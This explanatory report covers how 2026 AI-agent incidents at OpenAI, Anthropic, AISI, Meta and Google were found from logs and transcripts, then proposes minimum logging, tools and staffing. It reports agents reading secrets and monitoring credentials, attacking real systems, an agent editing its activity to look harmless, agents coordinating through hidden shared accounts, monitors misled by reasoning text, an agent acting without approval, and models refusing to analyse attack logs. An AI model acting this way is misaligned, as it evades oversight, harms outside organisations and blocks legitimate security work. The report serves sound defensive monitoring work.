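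Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents read 956 stored secrets in OpenAI's own systems, including credentials from its security monitoring tool. It does not report that they altered any logs, but agents with that kind of access might be able to interfere with evidence of what they did.

Hugging Face noticed the intrusion sooner. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, dates the detection to earlier that week. According to SecurityBrief UK, the company used a language model to sort its security data, and a combination of signals revealed the intrusion. The company then ran analysis agents over more than 17,000 logged events to rebuild the timeline and separate real damage from decoys. Tom's Hardware reports that this work initially ran into difficulty because two Anthropic models refused to analyse the attack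 logs.

Hugging Face could tell that an autonomous agent system was responsible for the July 2026 attack, but it did not learn whose system it was until OpenAI got in touch on 20 July. The company's later timeline, quoted in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, covers about 17,600 actions that investigators "were able to recover", but the number they could not recover is unknown.

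OpenAI has since stopped giving new research work the shared credential. It also plans to add more monitoring and alerts, automated checks of agents' reasoning text, and a centralised process for responding to incidents. The centralised process comes closest to addressing the failure in June, when the people who had read the alert were not the ones who could have acted on its full meaning.

### Anthropic's unread transcripts

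Anthropic found three incidents in its cybersecurity evaluations only after OpenAI had disclosed one. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) says that staff began searching old test runs on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement, and by the next day had found the three incidents among 141,006 runs. The oldest dated from April. Anthropic could initially reach two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

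The transcripts of the oldest incident had therefore been available for about three months. Finding the incidents took a day once someone looked for them. Anthropic acknowledges that it and Irregular, the security company that ran the test environment, could have reviewed the transcripts or network logs more thoroughly.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company watched some high-risk tests live but generally ran automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. The three incidents involved six runs. A random 1% sample would have had about a 6% chance of including at least one of those runs.

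A general shortage of engineers does not explain the gap in Anthropic's monitoring well. Earlier in the year the company had moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its security programme had increased monitoring of its own machines. Anthropic says this work left out evaluations, especially those run by outside companies.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the July search also overlooked a set of transcripts from runs with internet access. Staff came across them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and found the fourth incident, which was then about seven months old. The transcripts existed, but the people searching in July did not know to include them.

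Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan looked for signs of internet access and flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. At half an hour each, people would have needed about 2,500 working years to read the flagged transcripts alone. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

A model that reads transcripts can still be misled by them. Anthropic tested one of its after-the-fact monitors on the incident in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions. Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor treated the activity as permitted. When researchers removed the reasoning text and left the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

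Removing the reasoning text would not always help. In the incident involving an unreleased research model, the same monitor would probably have missed the harm if the model had not noticed it and written about it in its reasoning. Running the monitor both with and without the reasoning would probably have caught both incidents, at roughly twice the cost.

Even with complete transcripts, Anthropic could not establish why the models acted as they did. In July, it said that the models appeared to have attacked real systems because they believed these were part of a simulation. In September, it wrote that it should not have made such strong claims based solely on what Claude had said. When researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each tool result on its own, the copies classified 79% as evidence of a real system. In the original run, only about 1% of the model's actions included a clear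 statement that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model's reasoning was biased towards continuing the task, but could not find a single root cause.

In one company's system, Claude Opus 4.7 found user accounts that earlier intruders seemed to have created. Anthropic suspects that the intruders were other AI agents, but this remains unconfirmed.

Most of the changes since then add software or people to read records that already existed. Anthropic now runs a classifier that monitors tests live, blocks an attempted escape before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The company has also extended after-the-fact monitoring to most of its internal use of agents. Outside companies that test unreleased models with reduced safeguards must continuously monitor the agents' reasoning, actions and network traffic.

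Alerts help only if reviewers take them seriously. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed its automated warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so the tasks stayed in use longer than they should have.

### The AISI test

AISI noticed its incident within about three days, through a log unrelated to agents. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July security staff saw data leaving a test system through an anonymity network. The team running the test began reading the agent's activity within minutes and had stopped every run within an hour. Later checks of all 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of them, the earliest from 25 July.

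The transcripts could have revealed the behaviour from the start, but AISI had no monitor designed to watch the test as it ran. It relied on general security monitoring, and one agent happened to use a kind of connection that looked suspicious. An agent that used only ordinary connections might have carried on for longer.

One agent proposed a malicious change to a public software project. When someone challenged the proposal publicly, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The public page alone could have misled an investigator, but AISI could check it against the transcript.

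AISI had set its agents to work separately, but one left public messages offering to collaborate and explaining how to reuse accounts it had created. Later agents found and used those accounts. The agents had in effect formed a multi-agent system without a shared trace, so a reviewer who read only a later agent's transcript would not see where the accounts came from.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that they were acting in the real world. It is introducing live monitoring and is checking past tests for similar behaviour that nobody noticed.

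### Meta, Google and a workplace agent

Meta's first statement about its own test incident was much less informative. Meta said on 6 August that a misconfiguration at Irregular had given a model internet access, and that the model had exploited a flaw in another company's service, according to ABC News' *Meta says its AI model hacked another company, adding to worries about bots* (2026). Meta promised a report after its investigation. It did not say who had noticed the incident, how long that took or what the logs contained, so readers cannot tell whether a record was missing or unread. Google has also confirmed that its models entered real companies' systems during tests, and The Indian Express put the number of companies at three in *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (2026).

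These cases are not fully independent. ComplexDiscovery reports that Irregular ran the test environments in the Anthropic and Meta incidents and in a separate one involving OpenAI, so the three disclosures may reflect weaknesses at one supplier. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that Irregular plans to document its test set-ups better and to adopt log-monitoring tools that can handle "the extreme amount of data generated by the traffic". This suggests that the company had plenty of data but too little capacity to read it.

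Meta also had an incident in everyday work in March 2026. Futurism reports that an engineer asked an in-house agent to analyse a colleague's question on an internal forum, and the agent posted its answer there without the engineer's approval. Another employee followed the incorrect advice, and for almost two hours engineers could see sensitive company and user data they had no permission to view.

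The account draws on company communications and an incident report, so Meta could reconstruct the main steps. But the agent's trace would probably not show the harm, because it happened after the agent had finished, when a person acted on its answer. An ordinary business could easily have the same problem, since agents often hand their work to people.

Meta is not a typical business, though, and this incident involved one agent. None of these cases comes from a company like the insurer, where several agents pass routine work to one another, so they are weak evidence about how often such companies lack logs.

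### METR's review of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's monitoring is as good as it claims. In October 2026, METR published a review of the section on misalignment in high-stakes settings in Anthropic's risk report. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, mainly because the models had limited abilities, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

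METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led METR to believe that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is useful evidence because Anthropic has more money and expertise than most companies that use agents. But readers cannot examine the withheld examples, so they must rely on METR's judgement of how serious the weaknesses were.

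The public version of Anthropic's report included some unflattering material. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, thezvi lists a section on "unmonitored unrestricted agents with access to sensitive resources". Although nobody was monitoring these agents, they may still have kept full logs.

A report can withhold evidence without changing what readers should conclude. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the redacted material was not important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes.

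Such criticism can also lead to changes. In an earlier case, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates research. METR published an updated review in May and expected Anthropic to revise the public report along similar lines.

### Incidents that never become reports

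In the OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI cases, useful records existed before anyone understood what had happened. This does not show that missing records are rare, because Anthropic found its incidents by searching transcripts, which would miss any run that left no transcript.

Published incidents could greatly understate how often records are missing. Suppose agents cause 100 incidents, and 40 of them leave no usable records. Investigators find 30 of the 60 incidents with records, and customer complaints reveal four of the 40 without. If companies publish all 34, usable records will be missing in only 12% of the published incidents, although the true share is 40%.

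The setting adds to this bias. A developer testing a model has reason to keep the transcript, because it needs to know how the model performed. An insurer that uses agents to make payments can get those payments made without storing any of the agents' messages. Records can be missing in other systems too. In the 2023 theft of government email, the crucial log came only with a particular licence.

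Companies also choose what to disclose and when. Eight days after OpenAI first acknowledged its models' role, Fortune wrote that details were still coming out piecemeal, and OpenAI did not publish its full technical report until 26 August. Companies may prefer to publish incidents they can explain, which would favour those with good records. They may also prefer to hide cases in which staff ignored a warning, which would make unread records look less common than they are, but nobody knows which effect is larger.

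For these reasons, the reports cannot provide a rate for either problem. The insurer's £12,000 payment, for example, could easily go unreported. If the customer kept the money and no log held the original figure, the insurer would see only slightly higher costs that month. The reports do show that unread records can be a serious problem even at organisations with ample money and expertise.

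## The minimum logs, tools and staff an organisation would need

The AI developers in these incidents had useful records but were slow to read or act on them. An organisation about to connect its own agents has to decide what to record, how long to keep the records and who will read them. Existing rules only partly cover these decisions.

### Logging under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires logs only from systems it classes as high-risk. These are either part of a product that already needs safety approval, such as a medical device, or used for a sensitive purpose that the Act lists, such as choosing between job applicants.

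artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the rule on recording. A high-risk system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, and the logs must help people to notice risks, spot substantial changes to the system and monitor it in use. The Act prescribes exact fields for only one purpose, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must show at least when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input produced a match and who verified the result. For other high-risk systems, the developer has to work out which events matter.

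Article 19, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires providers, the companies that develop a system or sell it under their own name, to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Financial institutions keep these logs with the documents they already hold under financial services law. aai-institute's *Record keeping* describes a matching six-month duty in Article 26 for deployers, the organisations that use the system. Deployers must also be ready to suspend the system and report serious incidents, and they must assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it.

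None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems in regulated products. One stated reason is that technical standards were late. A system already in use on the relevant date stays exempt unless its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A company that launches hiring agents in November 2027 could run them for years without the required logs. But developers often change agents' models and prompts, and lawyers may argue about which changes are significant.

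The hypothetical insurer may never have to comply, because the Act's list covers pricing and risk assessment for life and health insurance, but not claims for damaged floors. Like every company that uses AI, the insurer does have a weaker duty to take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI.

### Unfinished standards

Technical standards are supposed to define adequate logging. Two European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, put a draft standard, *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), out for comment in May. It builds on an international draft, ISO/IEC 24970. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international text had reached its final draft stage and that neither standard was finished.

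VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025) summarises an earlier version of the international draft. Under that version, systems would log routine operation, automated checks and human interventions, and error records would include retries, fallbacks and escalations. The draft sets no fixed format, so two companies could both follow it and still produce logs that no tool can combine. The European draft has clauses on retention, protection and privacy, but none of its clause headings mentions handoffs or delegation.

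According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission must check a published standard against the Act and list it in the EU's Official Journal before authorities will presume that a company following it complies with the law. To save time, CEN and CENELEC (2025) decided to skip the final vote on AI standards that do well in the comment stage and to leave the comments for the next version. If the logging standard takes that route, a request to add handoffs may have to wait for the second edition.

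### Voluntary rules

Singapore's framework for AI agents deals more directly with multi-agent systems. CMS's *Singapore Issues Global First Agentic AI Model Governance Framework at Davos* dates it to 22 January 2026 and describes it as a best-practice guide, so it is not binding. Inside Privacy's *Singapore Issues Governance and Security Guidance for Agentic AI* reports that the framework warns that one agent's error can cascade through others and that parallel agents can take conflicting actions. The remedies involve staff as well as software. According to Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, organisations should divide responsibilities between decision-makers, product teams and security teams, decide when a person must approve an action, and audit regularly.

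The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023, before most companies had language-model agents. The framework recommends that organisations keep an inventory of their AI systems, monitor them in production and plan how staff will override or retire them, but it does not specify which fields to log when one agent hands a task to another. M-26-14 is binding on US civilian agencies, but its baseline does not require them to log the content of messages between agents.

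AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents, has the strictest requirement for chains of agents. Reid and colleagues report that it requires execution-chain logging, which is a record of the full sequence of steps across agents. The standard applies only to companies that choose to seek certification.

### Two sets of proposals

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) goes further than the rules, examining identifiers, real-time monitoring and activity logs as ways to find out where, why, how and by whom agents are used.

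An identifier accompanies an agent's output and shows that an agent, or a particular agent, produced it. In a request to another program, it can be a simple header. It can also carry an "agent card" listing details such as the agent's permissions, its goal and the people behind it. The insurer's bank could refuse any payment request without a valid card.

Real-time monitoring checks agents' actions as they happen and can pause an action until the user confirms it, much as a bank queries a suspicious card payment. It suits clear rules, such as a spending cap, because the software has to decide at once. It can also check several agents together, for instance to detect many small transfers that seem harmless separately but add up to a problem. It does not require anyone to store a log, so on its own it cannot help an organisation investigate a complaint three months later.

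Activity logs fill that gap. Chan and colleagues suggest that both the deployer and the providers of an agent's tools keep them, because each can see different effects of the agent's actions. The insurer can see how a policy lookup affected the assessment agent, while the database's operator can see what the agent did to the database. Organisations may also need to keep logs after an agent has shut down, because harm can appear later or a user may start a new agent with the old one's memory.

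Chan and colleagues offered these measures as options, but did not test them or call for their immediate adoption. Reid and colleagues give more definite advice to organisations that control all their agents. One of their main controls is the structured handoff, in which agents fill in a fixed form instead of writing free text. In their example, a claims-triage agent fills in the claim number, policy number, incident date, amount and supporting documents. Software can reject an incomplete form, and the form is a convenient place to attach logging. Reid and colleagues cite a study in which about one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents.

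A form would have accepted either £12,000 or £1,200, because both are valid amounts. The insurer could add a field that points to the source of the figure, such as the original claim form, so that software can compare the two. Without such a check, structured handoffs make an error easier to find but may not prevent it.

Reid and colleagues also advise on staffing. Each agent should have a named owner who is responsible for its settings and behaviour. Each reviewer should have a maximum workload, and managers should track how long approvals wait, how long reviewers spend on each and how many planted errors they catch. When workloads exceed the maximum, the organisation should slow the system down, pause less important agents or add reviewers. Reviewers also need the power to stop an agent, withdraw its tools or reverse its pending actions.

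### A minimum in nine parts

None of these rules or proposals provides a tested minimum. The table below combines them with evidence from surveys, experiments and incidents. It includes an item if an organisation without it could not establish which agent did what, on whose authority and with what result, or could not act on that information. The time limits in the tests are judgements that each organisation would adjust.

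| Item | Question it answers | Evidence for it | Pass test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory of agents with owners | Which agents exist, and who answers for each? | Half the most senior leaders in Monte Carlo's survey had discovered an agent using data or systems unknown to them | Pick ten agent accounts from bank, database and email logs. Each leads to an entry and to a person who accepts ownership |
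| An identity for each running copy | Which copy acted? | Without credentials, Alzahrani and Alaskar's relay logged the wrong agent in all 100 impersonation trials | Send a message in another agent's name. The system refuses it and logs both names |
| One trace ID across handoffs | What happened before and after? | A queue can split a trace without causing an error, as tianpan.co explains | Send a marked test claim through every agent. One search finds all its spans |
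| Required fields | Did the action follow the rules, and on whose authority? | Nian and colleagues showed that one missing field can make a rule undecidable | Check last month's actions against each rule. No result is "undecidable" for lack of a field |
| Protected storage | Has anyone changed or removed an entry? | Shaw's logs passed verification after losing their latest entries | On a copy, alter one entry and delete the newest. The checks detect both |
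| Retention period | Does the record still exist when someone asks? | Anthropic found one incident after about seven months | Retrieve a complete run from the last week of the period |
| Search tool | Can staff find the run in time? | Most builders in Monte Carlo's survey needed several tools or much manual work to trace a failure | Someone who did not build the system finds a run from a customer's complaint in 15 minutes |
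| Named reviewer with power to stop agents | Who reads the record and acts on it? | OpenAI's staff saw warning signs weeks before the company understood them | Ask the reviewer, without notice, to stop a test agent. It and any agents it started stop within five minutes |
| Regular reconstruction drill | Do the other eight work together? | Reid and colleagues recommend it as a test of the review process | Reviewers explain a planted fault correctly from the records alone |

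The evidence for these items is uneven. Experiments support separate identities and protected storage, though mostly on small test systems. The drill is a sensible expert recommendation, but no trial has tested it. No one has compared organisations that have all nine items with organisations that lack them, so a company could pass every test and still miss a kind of failure nobody anticipated.

An organisation needs to set a specific retention period for its logs. Six months would satisfy the AI Act, but the transcripts of Anthropic's incident were seven months old when they were found, so they would already have been deleted. A better starting point is the American rule, under which logs stay searchable for six months and retrievable for a year. An organisation that expects later complaints or lawsuits would need to keep them longer.

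The table omits several useful things. A model's reasoning text can suggest where to look, but it is not reliable enough to establish who or what caused an error. A firm with twenty runs a day can manage without AI that reads logs, although it saves time at a large company. A small set of agents can record every delegation in a required field, so a gateway that does this would be convenient but is not necessary.

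An organisation that cannot do everything at once should start with whatever creates or preserves records, because it cannot recover missing ones later. It should also give the reviewer the power to stop agents at this stage, since logs alone cannot stop a run of wrong payments. It can add a search tool a few weeks later, because the tool will also work on old records.

### The £12,000 payment with all nine in place

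Suppose the customer reports the overpayment after three months. The reviewer searches for the claim number and finds a single trace. The website's span and the form that triage copy 14 handed over both show £1,200. Assessment copy 3 received £1,200 and passed on £12,000, so the error arose there.

The payment span shows that the agents were acting for the head of claims, who had authorised routine claims only up to £2,000. The approval field is empty, and the approval system's log is complete for that day, so the payment also broke the rule on human approval. According to the inventory, one owner is accountable for the assessment agent, which changed the figure, and another for the payment agent, which should have checked for approval. The reviewer stops both agents and searches six months of traces for other payments that differ from the amount on the claim form.

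The reviewer may still not learn why the assessment agent added an extra zero, and rerunning the claim may not reproduce the error. But the records are enough to correct the payment, find other affected customers and assign responsibility, which the manager and the regulator need first.

This estimate of how many reviewers the insurer needs assumes 10,000 payments and 21 working days a month, and half an hour to read each run. Staff review every payment above £5,000 and five randomly chosen runs a day. The insurer also uses an automatic check, which wrongly flags 1.2% of harmless payments, the rate in the Aegis tests.

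| Reason for reading the run | Runs a month | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Payment above £5,000 | 60 | 30 |
| Random sample | 105 | 52.5 |
| False alarm | 120 | 60 |
| Total | 285 | 142.5 |

One full-time reviewer has 168 hours a month, which is enough for the work in theory. In practice, it would leave little time for genuine alarms and none for holidays, so the insurer would need at least two trained people. If it also limited each reviewer to 12 runs a day, or six hours of reading, one person could read 252 runs a month, 33 fewer than required. The insurer could cut the random sample to three a day, which would bring the total to 243, or reduce the false alarms. Engineers' time is additional and harder to estimate because it depends on how often the agents change.

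### How to run the drill

Reid and colleagues suggest sampling completed jobs and asking reviewers to reconstruct what happened, why, on what evidence and where someone could have intervened. The organisation then measures how accurate the reviewers were, how long they took and which handoffs they missed. Reid and colleagues also suggest planting errors. The reconstruction exercise works best on jobs with planted errors, because the organiser already knows which step was at fault, while experts may disagree about that in a real failure.

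At the insurer, an engineer could alter one handoff on a test copy of the system and give the reviewer only a customer's complaint. The reviewer has two hours to find the run, identify the copy of the agent and the step where the figure changed, decide whether the payment broke a rule, name the owner and list other affected claims, and then has to stop the agent. A second person tries the same case separately. If both fail at the same point, the fault is probably in the records or the search tool. If only one fails, training may be the better remedy.

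Passing a few drills is weak evidence that reviewers are reliable. If each quarterly drill has one planted case, reviewers who would fail half of all cases still have about a 6% chance of passing all four in a year. With five cases a quarter, passing all twenty would make a failure rate above about 14% unlikely, at the usual 95% level of confidence. Drills are therefore better at revealing weaknesses than at certifying that there are none. Organisers should also vary the faults, or reviewers will learn to look for a familiar one, such as an extra zero.

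### A small firm's version

A common objection is that small firms cannot afford any of this. For example, a wholesaler with eight employees and no engineer might handle 20 invoices a day with two agents, one that reads suppliers' invoices and one that prepares payments.

The inventory can be a spreadsheet with two rows, one for each agent. Each agent gets its own account, and the firm switches on tracing in the product it already uses, or chooses a product that has it. Every night the software copies the log to storage that neither agent can edit. The bank statement provides an independent record of payments. The office manager is the named reviewer and can stop an agent by disabling its account. The owner stands in during holidays. Twice a year, the owner alters a test invoice and asks the manager to find out what happened.

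At the prices assumed for 1,000 runs a day, 20 runs a day would cost less than $10 a month to store and load, even if the software saved every full prompt. The manager could not read every run, which would take ten hours a day, but could read every payment above a chosen limit and two others each week. The hardest part would be setting up the trace correctly, and the firm might have to pay a contractor for a day or two.

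The firm could also use fewer agents. Reid and colleagues advise organisations to consider whether a fixed sequence of model calls could replace an autonomous agent. If the wholesaler's software always extracts an amount, compares it with the order and sends the payment to the manager for approval, the firm has fewer possible paths to record and explain.

EU law makes some allowance for an organisation's size, but mostly outside its record-keeping rules. In 2026, the European Union extended several concessions for small companies, including lower maximum fines, to somewhat larger ones. Even with these concessions, a small firm whose agents screen job applicants will need to keep records starting in December 2027.

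### Agents that cross company boundaries

Once an outside company's agent joins the chain, the insurer can no longer install everything itself. An outside agent can join without the insurer deciding to allow it. Reid and colleagues point out that a system designed for human customers changes when a customer sends an AI agent to deal with it. The insurer should therefore record whether a claim came through an agent, where it can tell.

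The insurer can agree on rules in advance with a regular partner, such as the loss adjuster. Reid and colleagues propose a shared way to verify identities, a tamper-evident shared log, and a signed record from each company of what its own agents did. The signature commits the adjuster to its account but does not prove that the account is true. The contract could also require the adjuster to return the insurer's trace ID with every result, keep its records for the same period as the insurer, and produce them within a few days. The two companies should then run a drill together, because they may be unable to match their logs even if both are complete.

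Speed makes mistakes between companies harder to undo. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a buyer authorises an agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then corrects the limit to $10,000 during the negotiation. The agent checked its limit only at the start, so it closes the deal above $10,000. The seller has done nothing wrong and may refuse to cancel. A log of the limit at purchase would show what went wrong, but checking the limit again before closing the deal would have prevented the mistake. A cooling-off period would have given the buyer a chance to withdraw.

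No such agreement covers strangers' agents. The insurer can log what it received and sent and limit what any visiting agent can trigger, but it cannot expect to trace the claim back inside the customer's agent. The minimum therefore covers only the insurer's side, and a person should approve anything costly that depends on the other side's account.

### Privacy and secrets

Detailed logs create privacy and security risks. An insurance claim can include medical details, bank accounts and photographs of someone's home, and a log that saves every prompt copies them all. Chan and colleagues note that such logs may count as personal data under EU law. They add that if agents do more and more on people's behalf, the agents' logs will also become a record of what those people do. An employer could use the logs to watch its staff, and an intruder could find passwords in them.

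Recording less text is part of the answer. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders, such as "customer ID", while separate software inserts the real values after checking that the recipient is allowed to receive them. The insurer's trace could then hold the amount, the times, the agents and the approval, with a reference to the invoice in the claim file, which the insurer already keeps and controls who can open. The insurer could also keep the trace for a year but delete any free text in it sooner.

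Access can also vary, and Chan and colleagues distinguish between the amount of detail a person can see and the number of records they can open. A manager who tracks error rates needs only totals. A reviewer might see traces without names and open a named record only for a specific complaint. Chan and colleagues cite the US commodities regulator, which collects identifying details about traders whose dealings exceed a threshold. The insurer could likewise limit full text to payments above £5,000 and claims in dispute.

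These measures reduce the conflict without removing it. A note such as "invoice blurred, please check" may explain an error, but it is in the same free text as the customer's private details. If the insurer deletes that text after a month, it protects the customer's privacy but may be unable to explain a mistake to them later. Keeping the text and tightly restricting access to it seems better when a decision greatly affects someone. The insurer can safely delete much more of the text in routine messages that lead to no action.

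### Would tighter permissions do more good?

A bank interface that refused every payment above £5,000 without a matching approval would probably have stopped the £12,000 payment. An organisation that can make only one improvement should limit the irreversible actions its agents can take before working on its logs. Reid and colleagues recommend giving each agent only the authority its task needs, narrowing that authority at every handoff and checking it again before each sensitive action.

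Permissions cannot stop a wrong action that is within the limit. If the assessment agent changed £1,200 to £1,800, every permission check would pass, and only comparing the figure with the claim form or reading the trace would expose the error. Tight limits also prevent agents from doing some useful work, so managers will be tempted to loosen them. Records of refused requests and approved exceptions would show which limits are too strict.

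An organisation needs logs to confirm that its limits on agents worked, and limits to stop agents from editing the logs. A permission check is a good moment to write a record, because the software already has the agent's identity, the requested action and the relevant limit.

### When a supplier holds the logs

Many organisations rent their agents and never see the full record. The AI Act does not entirely solve this, because Article 19 covers only logs under the provider's control. It may give the insurer no legal right to any part of the record held by a model company or cloud host. American agencies had a similar problem when the email logs they needed were available only with a particular licence.

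The best time to deal with this is before signing a contract. Human Resources Online's *New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI to guide Singapore organisations* reports that, under Singapore's framework, buyers should check for separate identity tokens for each agent and detailed logs of tool use and access. If a product lacks them, buyers should consider alternatives. During the sales trial, the insurer could ask the supplier to export one complete run and then apply the tests in the table to it. It should also ask how long the supplier keeps logs, since some business customers pay for services that keep almost none. Chan and colleagues found that even Google's no-logging option kept logs for 72 hours.

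A small firm has little power to change a large supplier's terms, but it can keep its own records. The wholesaler can save each invoice it sends to the agent, each answer it receives and each payment it makes. It could then spot a wrong amount and tell that the error arose inside the supplier's product, though not at which step. This may be enough for two agents and 20 invoices a day. An insurer that pays thousands of claims should treat a supplier's refusal to provide traces as a reason to buy elsewhere.

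Strict requirements could also make users rely on a few large suppliers, including ones that collect far more data than necessary. Chan and colleagues warn that this may happen if banks and other services accept only agents from certified companies. They suggest free, open-source tools for identifiers and independent bodies to certify them, on the model of Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that gives websites free security certificates. That would let a small firm identify its own agents without buying them from a dominant supplier.
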